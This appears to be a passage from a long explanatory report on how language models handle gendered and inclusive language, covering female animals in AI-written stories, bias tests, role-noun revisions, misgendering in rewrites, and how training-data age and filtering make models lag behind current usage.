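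The labels are accurate enough for these conclusions. In a check of 200 stories, the program that linked pronouns to animals was almost always right, but about one in five of the stories it labelled female were mislabelled. If that error rate held across all the stories, the true share of female animals would be below 2%.

### Does avoiding gender include anyone?

Most of the neutral stories used "it", which English speakers have long used for animals, so their neutrality doesn't necessarily show a shift toward inclusive language. Singular "they", the newer choice, appeared in only two of the models' 23,800 stories. GeekWire reports that about 3% of the human stories used singular "they". By test 2, the models therefore lag behind people on this form, even though they avoid gender more often. The result is weak evidence of how models write about humans, because calling a person "it" is dehumanising.

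Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality can also exclude. A child who reads many such stories will meet plenty of male animals and plenty without a gender, but almost no female ones. They recommend that developers aim for a more even mix of genders, with neutral characters as one option among several. This helps include women, and it could also help include non-binary readers if some characters use "they" or a neopronoun.

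The comparison with people gives their argument some support. In the river stories, the models' share of neutral animals was 19 percentage points higher than the human share. Male animals were about a fifth less common than in the human stories, while female animals were about four fifths less common. If neutral wording had replaced both genders evenly, the two reductions would have been the same size.

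The differences between models suggest that the shortage of female animals is a separate problem from neutrality, though neutral wording can hide it. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model and had the second-highest share of female animals. Among its gendered animals, 78% were male, close to the 75% for humans. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral model, and nearly all its gendered animals were male. Making GPT-5.1 less neutral without changing anything else would mainly produce more male animals.

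Readers seem to imagine an animal called "it" as male more often than female, though the neutral wording allows either. Publishers Weekly cites a 1987 study in which mothers reading aloud called animals of unstated gender male 95% of the time. Today's parents might do better, but people in the 2025 survey also favoured male animals by three to one when they chose a gender.

The strength of the argument depends on the kind of text. A story's writer invents the characters and can make half of them female. But in a job advertisement or a guide for tenants, the reader's gender is unknown, and using "she" half the time would be odd. Neutral nouns and singular "they" are the obvious way to include everyone in such texts, and the animal study doesn't contradict this.

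It is also unclear why the models avoid gender. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that companies use neutrality to avoid bias, but calls this a hypothesis because most of the models are proprietary. GeekWire presents it as a finding. The variation between animals makes a general policy of neutrality less likely. GPT-5.1 used neutral wording for 99% of birds but made more than 77% of dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice male. People also treated birds as neutral more often than any other animal, so some of the pattern may come from English usage.

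### Do the tests change the answer?

A model might write more inclusively in a test than in everyday use. Gao and Kreiss (2025) examined this in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* by varying how much a prompt looked like a test of gender bias. They asked six open models about people with physical features such as a moustache or long hair. One version of the prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by the feature. Other versions replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun", turned the sentence into a question with an answer to fill in, or did both.

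They measured the change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the pronouns' shares:

change = ½ × (|difference in "he"| + |difference in "she"| + |difference in "they"|)

For example, if the shares of "he", "she" and "they" were 60%, 20% and 20% in one version and 30%, 20% and 50% in the other, the change would be ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, meaning that 30% of the probability moved from "he" to "they". In the experiment, the change averaged around 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding a question or instruction.

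Prompts that looked more like a gender test consistently raised the share of "they" and lowered that of "he", while the effect on "she" varied between models. The share of "they" rose even though the prompt asked for a "gendered pronoun", which "they" is not. When Gao and Kreiss reworded two existing tests of gender bias to make gender more prominent, the measured bias changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

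The researchers do not claim that the models know when someone is testing them. Text that discusses gender probably contains "they" more often than other text, and a model that has learned this will write "they" more often after a prompt about gender. Part of the change could also come from the task, since asking for any word that comes to mind is different from asking for a pronoun.

Either way, tests that mention gender probably overestimate how often models write "they" in ordinary use. The French prompts are everyday questions and avoid this problem, so their high rates of masculine generics are more credible. The animal prompt included an instruction but didn't mention gender, so its wording may have made the models slightly more neutral. That wording probably doesn't explain the missing female animals, because in Gao and Kreiss's experiment "she" became more common relative to "he"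 when the prompt looked more like a test.

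## Do models call older forms more correct, or restore them when editing?

Models favor neutral role nouns more than they favor singular "they". When asked to revise texts, models replaced words like "fireman" with neutral ones more often than the reverse. But older models gave singular "they" a very small share of the probability when a prompt asked for "correct" or "natural" English, and newer ones sometimes changed it to "he" or "she" when rewriting a text. Some researchers see a conservative leaning in such results, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the preferences themselves.

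### Language ideology

Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, follows the linguist Michael Silverstein (1979) in defining a language ideology as a set of beliefs that people use to explain or justify how they think their language works. A common example is the belief that the standard variety of a language is inherently better than the others. Another is the claim that "they" can't refer to one person, which sounds like a point of grammar but also implies that some non-binary people have chosen an incorrect word for themselves.

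Ugwuanyi calls language models "ideological actors". A University of Toronto group makes a narrower claim, that a model can produce text reflecting an ideology without having beliefs. In three studies, the group examined whose word choices a model's resemble, how a request for "correct" language changes the model's choices, and how models justify their edits.

### BERT and people with different views

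Watson, Beekhuizen and Stevenson (2023), in *What social attitudes about gender does BERT encode?*, started from an experiment in which 301 English speakers in the United States had completed sentences such as "Sally is a ___ from Utah" by choosing between "firewoman", "fireman" and "firefighter". The participants had also answered a questionnaire about the social roles of women and men. The researchers used these answers to sort them into three groups of about 90. "Conservative" here refers to the group with the most rigid views on these roles, not to supporters of a particular party.

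BERT splits words such as "firefighter" into pieces, which makes a direct comparison of the nouns' probabilities unfair. The researchers used Bayes' rule instead:

P(noun | rest of sentence) ∝ P(rest of sentence | noun) × P(noun)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right comes from BERT and measures how well the other words fit the noun. The second is the noun's frequency, relative to its two alternatives, in text like BERT's training data.

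The table shows the probability that BERT typically gave to the form a participant chose. The figures are geometric means calculated from the published log likelihoods, assuming these use natural logarithms. Random guessing among three forms would score 33%.

| Participants' views on gender roles | Women's names | Men's names | All names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 24% | 36% | 29% |
| Moderate | 26% | 47% | 35% |
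| Conservative | 25% | 46% | 34% |

BERT matched moderates and conservatives somewhat better than progressives, but it matched none of the three groups well. With women's names it did worse than random guessing for all three, because it gave too much probability to masculine nouns, as in "Sally is a fireman". Even conservative participants seldom chose masculine nouns for these names. Masculine nouns are more common in the training text, and the formula builds that frequency into the result. BERT's choices therefore seem to reflect word frequency more than any group's views.

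For singular "they", the researchers used a second experiment in which 160 people rated how natural the pronoun sounded after phrases such as "my sister" or "the dentist". They correlated these ratings with BERT's surprisal at "they" across 335 sentences. A perfect match would be −1, because surprisal should fall as naturalness rises. The correlation was −0.59 for the people least accepting of non-binary identities, −0.60 for the middle group and −0.43 for the most accepting.

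Part of this difference could be statistical noise, because the most accepting group had only 24 members, compared with 42 and 80 in the other two. Averages from fewer people are less reliable, which tends to weaken a correlation. BERT did match the participants on some finer distinctions. For both, "they" was less likely after "my friend" than after "the dentist", and least likely after "my sister".

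### Asking for "correct" language

In January 2025, Watson and colleagues published a larger study, *Do language models practice what they preach?*, with nine models, 52 sets of role nouns and 40 sentences containing pronouns. They combined each sentence with 40 names, half of them typical of one gender ("Emma", "David") and half not ("Hayden", "Casey"). They measured the neutral form's share of the probability:

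share = P(neutral) / (P(neutral) + P(feminine) + P(masculine))

Each prompt opened with an instruction, then asked for the best word to complete a sentence. Seven of the instructions asked for language with a desirable quality, such as "correct", "grammatical", "standard" or "natural". Three asked the model to sound "progressive", "liberal" or "conservative". Six more described values without a political label, such as avoiding misgendering or following tradition.

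For each sentence and name, the researchers checked whether the share under the "correct" and "natural" prompts was closer to the share under the progressive prompts or under the conservative prompt. For example, if "they" had a share of 5% in "correct" language, 4% in conservative language and 12% in progressive language, "correct" would count as closer to conservative, because it is 1 percentage point from conservative and 7 from progressive.

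For role nouns, "correct" language was closer to progressive language in some models and to conservative language in others. For singular "they", it was closer to conservative language, excluding two of the nine models, which did not use "they" more when prompts asked for progressive language or values. When the prompts referred to values instead of political labels, "correct" language was closer to conservative language in almost all comparisons, for both role nouns and pronouns.

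Watson and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of word differ because neutral role nouns have had more time to become standard. For many speakers, whatever their politics, "firefighter" is now the ordinary word, but many still reject "they" for a named person.

### What a stated pronoun changes

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much a prompt drew attention to the choice of word. They summarised each model's results with a beta regression, a statistical method for outcomes between 0 and 1. It adds up a number for each feature of the prompt, and a link function converts the total into a share. The paper does not name the link, but the usual choice is the logit:

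share = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the total for a plain sentence such as "Hayden left ___ computer on" is −3.25. A note that Hayden uses they/them pronouns adds 4.66:

plain sentence: 1 / (1 + e^3.25) ≈ 4%

with the note: 1 / (1 + e^(−1.41)) ≈ 80%

The same calculation gives the other figures below. They apply to a typical sentence and name.

| Model | Plain sentence | Prompt asks for gender-inclusive language | Prompt states they/them pronouns |
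|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 4% | 7% | 80% |
| Flan-T5 XL (Google) | 8% | 7% | 64% |

Stating the pronouns helped, as in other fill-in tests, but only text-davinci-003 also responded strongly to a general request for inclusive language. It was the only one of the nine models whose post-training included human ratings of answers. That training probably doesn't fully explain the result, because text-davinci-002, an earlier version without it, still reached about 56%.

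Llama 3.1 did not favour the older pronouns more when the prompt asked for the "best" word instead of the "most likely" one. The share of neutral pronouns rose slightly, from about 3% to 5%. The model gave "they" a low probability with both prompts, so there is little sign that it rates the word lower on quality than on likelihood.

### Do the results show a political leaning?

Watson and colleagues conclude that language models have a conservative bias in what they treat as "correct" English, but some of the differences behind this conclusion are tiny. In the three Llama models, prompts to sound progressive raised the share of neutral pronouns by only 2 percentage points compared with the prompt to sound conservative. In a range that narrow, "correct" language falling nearer to one end is weak evidence of political bias. The range was much wider in text-davinci-003, at 16 points for the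 political labels and 81 for the prompts about values.

A simpler explanation may also be that requests for correct and conservative language both leave the model near its default. Llama 3.1 gives neutral pronouns a share of about 4% when the prompt includes no style instruction, and neither request should raise that share. The comparison needed an unrelated instruction as a control, such as a request to sound cheerful. If "cheerful" language were also closer to conservative than to progressive, the test would be detecting the model's default rather than its idea of correctness.

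The prompts about values have a related weakness. One tells the model to avoid misgendering anyone, which is close to an instruction to write "they". The "correct" prompts had not changed, but the values prompts produced more neutral forms than the plain "progressive" label did, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this largely explains why the comparisons shifted toward conservative.

The BERT study cannot show that the models are more conservative than people, because Watson and colleagues did not ask people to complete the same prompts. In the rating experiment used for the study, only 16 of the 148 people whom the researchers could classify freely accepted "they" for someone with a gendered name, such as "Sophia". A model that gives "they" a low share after "Emma" may therefore match the judgements of most English speakers, including many progressive ones.

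The models are also a poor guide to current chatbots. The three from OpenAI predate ChatGPT, and the largest of the others had 8 billion parameters. Four of the nine had no post-training in following instructions, so they may not have been able to follow a request to "sound progressive". Still, asking for "correct" English did not bring out singular "they" in these models. That could matter to someone who asks for a correction and gets "he" back, whether or not the model has a political bias.

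### Revising role nouns

People usually ask chatbots to improve a text rather than fill in a missing word, so Watson and colleagues studied revision in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo revise 527 sentences from personal web pages. Each sentence appeared with a masculine, a feminine and a neutral role noun, and the prompt introduced the writer as a friend in one of nine ways, for a total of 14,229 prompts per model.

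When the models replaced a gendered noun, the new wording was usually neutral. They often used an alternative to the standard neutral noun, such as "outdoor enthusiast" for "outdoorsman". The researchers checked 300 of these alternatives and found that about 96% were neutral, so a model that removes "outdoorsperson" usually isn't restoring "outdoorsman". These models mostly pass test 5 for role nouns.

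The description of the friend strongly affected how often the models revised the noun. The published regression reports the odds of a revision, which are the probability that a model changes the noun divided by the probability that it keeps it. For a masculine noun, GPT-4o's odds were about 23 times as high when the friend was non-binary or used "they" as when the friend was a man or used "he". For the other three models, the odds were about 3 to 7 times as high. When the friend was a woman or a man, the models sometimes chose a noun of the matching gender instead of a neutral one.

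The models treated neutral nouns as nearly compulsory for non-binary people but optional for women and men. This fits the aim of including trans and non-binary people better than the aim of feminist reformers, who want "firefighter" used for everyone. For example, it leaves room for a trans woman who wants to be called a chairwoman.

Even when the gender stayed the same, the models revised more often if the prompt announced the friend's pronouns ("who uses he/him pronouns") than if it just used one ("his page"). Announcing them multiplied the odds of a revision by 11 for GPT-4o and by about 2.6 for the other models. Gao and Kreiss similarly found that "they" became more common when prompts mentioned gender. An ordinary request to tidy up a paragraph may therefore lead to fewer neutral nouns than the explicit prompts in this study did.

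One result does suggest a preference for older usage. The models were more likely to replace feminine nouns in sentences with stereotypically masculine content, but they were no more likely to replace masculine nouns in sentences with stereotypically feminine content. Watson and colleagues suggest that the models treat masculine nouns as more widely applicable, perhaps because writers long used them for everyone.

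### The reasons models give

The researchers also searched the models' explanations for words related to five themes. They compared cases where a model replaced a gendered noun and cases where it replaced a neutral one.

| Theme of the explanation | Gendered noun replaced | Neutral noun replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 29% | 6% |
| Modern | 11% | 5% |
| Professional | 10% | 12% |
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
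| Natural | 4% | 8% |

The models tended to give reformers' arguments when they removed "outdoorsman", but more often gave opponents' arguments when they removed "outdoorsperson". The opponents' arguments could discourage a user from writing the neutral word again, although the study did not measure any effect on users.

Such explanations were also uncommon. More than nine in ten explanations for replacing a neutral noun contained no word from the "natural" theme. The lists of theme words were rough too, because the researchers expanded them automatically. For example, "streamlined" counted toward the inclusive, modern and natural themes.

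Some objections to neutral nouns may simply be good editing. The 50 neutral nouns included "wingperson", "cow herder" (for "cowboy") and "maniac" (for "madman"), which a human editor might also find awkward or wrong for the sentence. Without human editors for comparison, it is hard to say how many removals were conservative.

The models' reasons varied with the word and person in the prompt. The same four models cited inclusiveness when removing one noun and standard usage when removing another. They mentioned inclusiveness in 58% of their explanations when the friend was non-binary and in 43% when the friend was a woman or a man. This variation is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has a single language ideology.

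### Rewriting texts about people

An edit can change someone's gender through pronouns as well as role nouns, and *ProText* covers both. Its 640 short English texts were written by 100 native speakers. Each text is about a person identified by a name, an occupation, a title or a family relationship, and calls that person "he", "she" or "they", or uses no pronoun. In April 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text once as journalism and once as humour.

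The study distinguished misgendering, which contradicts the original, from "gendering", which adds a gender that the original left open. When the text used "he" or "she", both models misgendered the person in fewer than 5% of rewrites. When the text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she". The added pronouns followed stereotypes, so a nurse tended to become "she" and a doctor "he". For neutral occupations such as "artist", the models added "he" more often than "she".

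Conservativity is clearest when a model replaced a form that was already inclusive. GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" in a text about a Mrs Thompson, but kept "they" inside a quotation. It also changed "salesperson" to "salesman". Gemini misread singular "they" as plural, so it changed one bad journalist to several and a neighbour called Mr Jackson to "the Jacksons".

Some of the changes count against the models less than others. The researchers had assigned the writer the unusual combination of "Mrs Thompson" and "they", and many human editors might have changed it too. The scoring rules also seem to count "she" as gendering when a model uses it for somebody's wife in a text without pronouns, although almost any reader would make the same assumption. This may partly explain why titles and family terms caused more errors than occupations. The results for occupations and neutral names are better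 evidence, because nothing in those texts justified a choice between "he" and "she".

The models sometimes made a text more gender-neutral than the original. For example, Gemini changed "he" to "they" for a florist and a hairdresser. The researchers saw such changes only when the original pronoun went against the stereotype for the occupation or the occupation had no stereotype. Neutral wording can therefore hide a man in a job associated with women, even though "they" is not considered an older form.

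It is unclear why models add a gender that the text leaves open. Hartmann describes a possibly related finding by Shore and colleagues (2025) that models could recognise an ambiguous pronoun when asked about the ambiguity, but still picked someone when asked whom the pronoun meant. A request for a news story likewise does not prompt a model to check whether the person's gender is known.

The test covered only two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two prompts. Kotek, one of the researchers, reports that reviewers asked for more of both, but expects that adding them would not change the results. That is plausible for similar models, but neither of the two tested is close to the best models of late 2026.

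### Summaries and the gender star

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries instead of rewrites. GPT-4o summarised invented meetings in 42 languages and dialects, 20 in each. The researchers counted a "gender mistake" when a summary contradicted a participant's stated gender and a "gender assumption" when it supplied one that nobody had stated. GPT-4o made fewer such errors when its prompt included instructions written for the meeting's language.

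Native speakers did not always agree with those instructions about what is correct. Ten speakers of each language rated the guidelines for inclusive writing from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.2, but it was only 3.7 among German speakers in Germany and 3.8 among those in Switzerland. They mainly disagreed about the gender star, which some wanted and others opposed because the spelling council had not accepted it.

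In the end, Sitaram and colleagues told the model to use the star sparingly, and only if the user had already used it. A proofreading model that followed this rule would leave "Schüler\*innen" in a text that already used it without adding it to one that didn't. It would pass test 5 without taking a position on whether the star is correct.

### Grammar correctors

Programs that correct grammar had trouble with singular "they" before chatbots were common. In 2023, researchers at the writing software company Grammarly tested three of them in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*. One program changed "their" to "his" in a sentence about the writer's best friend. Another typical error was changing "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists".

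The researchers took 195 sentences containing mistakes and replaced "he" or "she" with "they". They scored the programs with F0.5, a version of the F1 score that penalises needless corrections more heavily than missed mistakes. Scores were 6.2 to 9.5 percentage points lower with "they". In a separate set of 556 sentences, swapping masculine and feminine words changed the scores by less than one point, so the problem was specific to "they".

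The researchers suspected that the programs had been trained on too few examples of singular "they" compared with plural "they". They found sentences in which "he" or "she" clearly referred to a singular noun, changed the pronoun to "they" and adjusted the verb. Adding sentences that already contained "they" might not have helped, because most would have been plural. They then trained one of the programs, GECToR, further on a mixture of 50,000 of the altered sentences and 2.2 million ordinary ones.

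Extra training on the ordinary sentences alone left a gap of 5.9 points between the original texts and the versions with "they". Adding the new sentences reduced the gap to 1.4 points. In the 195 sentences, a linguist also counted the corrections that replaced singular "they" with a gendered pronoun, made the person plural or changed "themself" to "themselves". These fell from 32 to 8.

The new sentences made up only about 2% of the training data, and GECToR's score on the full test set barely changed. Its tendency to correct singular "they" had therefore not been helping it find real mistakes.

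## How does training on accumulated text favour older usage?

In pretraining, a word counts the same whether somebody wrote it last month or twenty years ago. When usage is changing, a model therefore learns a mixture of older and newer forms. How far it lags behind current usage depends on how fast usage is changing and how old the training text is. Developers can also increase the lag by the text they choose to leave out.

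### The average of past usage

Take a slot where writers can use either an older form or a newer one. Let pₜ be the newer form's share of those choices in year t, and wₜ the proportion of the training examples that come from that year. The model gives the newer form a probability q, which is the same for every year as long as nothing in the text reveals the date. Training adjusts q to make the average surprisal as small as possible:

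average surprisal = −Σ wₜ [pₜ log₂ q + (1 − pₜ) log₂(1 − q)]

Writing p̄ for the weighted average Σ wₜ pₜ simplifies this to:

average surprisal = −p̄ log₂ q − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − q)

The minimum lies where the slope is zero, which is where p̄/q = (1 − p̄)/(1 − q). The only solution is q = p̄. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the average usage across its corpus, weighted by how much text each year supplies. Real models only approximate this average, partly because they split rare words into pieces.

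Suppose the newer form's share rises by five percentage points a year, from 5% in 2016 to 50% in 2025, and the training data contains the same amount of text from each year. The average share is 27.5%, a level that usage passed between 2020 and 2021. A model trained on this data would give the newer form little more than a quarter of the probability, even though writers in 2025 choose it half the time.

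The model's own writing can lag much further behind current usage. If it always picks the likelier word, it never writes the newer form while that form makes up less than half of its training text. If developers retrained the model every year on everything since 2016, and usage kept rising at the same rate, the newer form's average share of that text would not reach 50% until 2034, when writers would already be choosing it 95% of the time.

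For a form that grows steadily, the lag has a simple formula:

lag = yearly rise × average age of the text

In the example, the average age is 4.5 years, so the lag is 5 × 4.5 = 22.5 points. The lag changes if some years contribute more text than others.

| Training text | Share the model learns | When usage was at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts from each year | 27.5% | 2020 to 2021 |
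| Rising steadily, with ten times as much from 2025 as from 2016 | 35% | 2022 |
| Falling steadily, with ten times as much from 2016 as from 2025 | 20% | 2019 |
| Equal amounts, plus the same total again from before 2016, when nobody used the form | 13.75% | 2017 to 2018 |

Real changes are less regular. In the German press texts that Ochs and Rüdiger counted, the gender star was about twelve times as frequent from 2019 onward as it had been before. A model trained on equal amounts of that text for each year from 2015 through 2023 would write the star about 60% as often as journalists have since 2019.

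Averaging over accumulated text favours older usage only where usage has changed, whether or not the older form is inclusive. If a form's share has been stable for as long as the training text goes back, the average equals current usage. An inclusive form that was going out of fashion would appear too often in a model's writing. Most of the inclusive forms at issue here have spread recently, so averaging favours the older alternatives.

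### How old the training text is

Developers usually state a cutoff, the date at which they stopped collecting training text. The cutoff gives the age of the newest text, but how far a model lags behind current usage depends on the average age of its training text.

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues estimated which period's text a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and found the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity, which they called the effective cutoff. For models trained on the Pile, a public collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method correctly identified that month. RedPajama included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model trained on it best matched the 2019 versions of the articles.

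Cheng and colleagues traced the mismatch between models' stated and effective cutoffs to two causes. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old material, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The programs developers use to remove duplicates also miss copies that differ slightly. Several old versions of an article can therefore outweigh the current one. The two cutoffs did match for *New York Times* articles. A news article normally stays as it was published, so it has no older versions to outweigh it.

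A second way to date a model uses verb tense. People continue "In 1960 there" with "was", and "In 2040 there" with "will". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for the first year after which a model gives present and future verbs more probability than past ones. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, this year was off by an average of 0.85 years from the end of the training data, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method.

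| Model | End of training data | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that verb tense is the better guide to a model's cutoff, but the Wikipedia dates are probably more relevant for predicting how a model uses pronouns. The tense after "In 2022 there" depends on text that mentions 2022, and little of that is very old. A sentence such as "Somebody left ___ umbrella" has no date, so text from every period contributes to the choice of pronoun, much as every copy of an article contributes to its perplexity. The Wikipedia collection ends in April 2023, which explains at most eight months of the gaps in the table.

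The tense experiment also supports the averaging account directly. The OLMo 2 training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each verb tense followed "In [year] there". The models' probabilities closely matched these counts. After a second stage of pretraining on a smaller, more carefully selected collection, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Text that comes late in training can therefore have more influence than expected from its volume, so developers can reduce the lag without discarding old text.

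Knowledge of recent events is a poor sign of up-to-date usage. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated news and found that Grok-4's knowledge ended in late 2024, matching xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. A model can learn about an event from a few reports, but those reports barely change the average frequency of a pronoun in its training data.

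Developers train language models on what people have already written, then use them on what people write later. Lazaridou and colleagues describe this problem in *Mind the Gap* (2021). According to Kocur's summary in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), they found that models perform worse on later text and that making a model larger does not by itself solve this. Luu and colleagues (2022), whom Kocur also cites, found that further pretraining recovered only part of the loss across eight tasks. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) similarly reports that the age of the pretraining text affects a model's behaviour, and that later finetuning reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. These results are not specific to gendered language, but they suggest that post-training on recent examples would only partly correct a model's lag behind current usage.

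### What a date in the prompt can change

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the term "value-lock" for a social risk of fixed training data. Movements for social change often try to change language too, and a model trained on earlier text can keep spreading the wording they have worked to replace.

The training text is fixed in the sense that nothing written after the cutoff can influence the model. But the usage a model learns from it is less fixed than the word suggests, because the text contains the habits of many years and many kinds of writers. The simple average applies only when the prompt gives no clue about the date. With a clue, a model that has learned how usage differs between years would weight them differently:

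P(newer form | prompt) = Σ P(year t | prompt) × pₜ

Suppose that in the invented example, mentioning 2025 gives that year 80% of the weight and spreads the other 20% evenly over all ten years. The newer form's probability rises from 27.5% to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 27.5% = 45.5%. This removes most of the lag, but software that always picked the more likely word would still never write the newer form.

The clearest evidence that dates can have this effect comes from place names. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that could usually name the new provinces when a question mentioned the reform. When asked about an old address with no mention of the reform or a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, six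 models gave the new name every time. They had been using the old name by default, and anyone testing them only with undated questions would have wrongly concluded that they didn't know the new one.

Some of these plain questions named a district that the reform had abolished, so answering in the old terms was not unreasonable. Phan and Nguyen did not examine the models' training data, and they offer the abundance of older text only as a possible explanation for the default.

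The date's position also mattered. With today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models that answered without reasoning steps still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. Moving the date into the question, with the "as of" wording, cut GPT-6's share of such answers by 74 percentage points. A chatbot may therefore write as if it were several years earlier even when its system prompt includes the date.

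Grammatical habits seem harder to change than facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave a small OLMo 2 model a current year in its system prompt, using each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. After further training with such prompts, the model stated the given year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Of the other models they tested, a much larger Qwen model did best on tense, at 53.3%. The test was demanding because most of the years were decades or centuries away from anything in the training text. The date was also in the system prompt, where it had little effect on province names either.

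A date alone might have little effect on pronouns, because choosing between "his" and "their" is more like choosing a tense than recalling a province. Neither study tested this. Other wording in a prompt may be a stronger cue, because usage varies more between writers than between neighbouring years. A text that already contains "Schüler:innen" almost certainly comes from somebody who writes that way. The German models that hardly ever produced "xier" without an example could use it when an introduction already contained it.

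### Models that stop at a given year

Researchers can study the effect of a corpus's age by training models only on text from before a chosen date. Kocur describes several such projects. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, trained on news and old versions of Wikipedia. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

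Kocur trained three models on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Writers of the period spelled the word for "commission" either "komisya" or "komisja", and new rules in 1918 made the second spelling the only standard one. When Kocur gave the models text in the older spelling, they continued in it. Two models trained on modern Polish did so only partly, although the text clearly used the older spelling. This is a closer parallel to the gender star than province names are, because the two spellings mean the same thing and differ only by convention. The result suggests that the surrounding text can bring back a minority spelling, but not reliably.

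The largest of the three models also assigned much lower probability to words from after 1918 than to words from the period, a difference of about 3.1 bits per byte of text. The modern models showed no such gap.

Kocur mentions uses in forecasting, where the training data must not include later text, and in historical research. The yearly English models would also be well suited to measuring inclusive forms, which Kocur does not mention. Researchers could compare each model's share for singular "they" with the average in all text up to that year and with the share in text from that year alone. Accumulated text would explain the lag if the models matched the average, but if they fell below it, some of the lag would have to come from the models' design. However, the TiMaGPT models are only about as large as the smallest GPT-2 and might fail with pronouns for unrelated reasons.

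### What filters remove

Before training, developers remove text that seems offensive or badly written, and this can lower a form's share of the data by removing text from the people who use it most. Suppose that 2% of documents come from communities that use a new pronoun in half of the possible places, and that all other documents use it in 1%. The pronoun's overall share is about 2%. If a filter deletes half of the first group and nothing else, it removes only 1% of all documents, but the pronoun's share falls by about a quarter, to about 1.5%.

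The best-known case is C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from a 2019 web crawl and that several developers later reused. The researchers discarded any page containing a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms, whatever the context. Dodge and colleagues (2021) audited C4 and found that such lists also remove harmless writing by queer people and sex educators, and ordinary mentions of identities.

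The same blocklist causes most of the problem in a newer audit. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran four filters on English sentences from a 2024 web crawl and compared how often each flagged sentences that mention different groups.

| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual terms, used for C4 | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 66.9% |
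| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| Dolma, a classifier for toxic text | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 18.6% |
| HateBERT, a classifier for abusive text | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Only the blocklist flagged mentions of transgender people, women and non-binary people much more often than mentions of the comparison groups. The slur list and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender and non-binary mentions slightly less often. A developer who dropped the blocklist would avoid most of this disparity while still filtering.

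Stranisci and colleagues describe these percentages as rates among sentences that at least one filter had flagged. That cannot be quite right, because the four rates for each group would then add up to at least 100%, and those for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. But all the sentences came from documents in which some filter had found a problem, so the percentages do not show what proportion of all such mentions on the web a filter would delete. The differences between groups are more informative than the size of the rates.

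Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the filters probably perform better on ordinary text than this figure suggests.

The audit counted mentions of people, not pronouns, so the effect on inclusive forms is an inference. It is plausible because "they" and neopronouns were very common in the documents by and about LGBTQ people that Cao and Daumé III collected. Neopronouns would be affected most, since they rarely occur elsewhere.

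### Changing the text and retraining

A match between a model's output and its training text does not prove that the text caused the output. To test that, researchers have to change the text and train the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with two OLMo 2 models in *Rewriting History*. They asked the models which person the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." They then selected sentences that a model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job but wrong when it did not.

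They then took a short stretch of the text the model had been trained on just before the test and found the documents that mentioned these jobs. They changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones for jobs held mostly by men, and feminine pronouns to masculine ones for jobs held mostly by women. They repeated the training from the model's earlier state with the altered documents, leaving everything else the same. The bias fell in both models and for both groups of jobs. The changes affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens.

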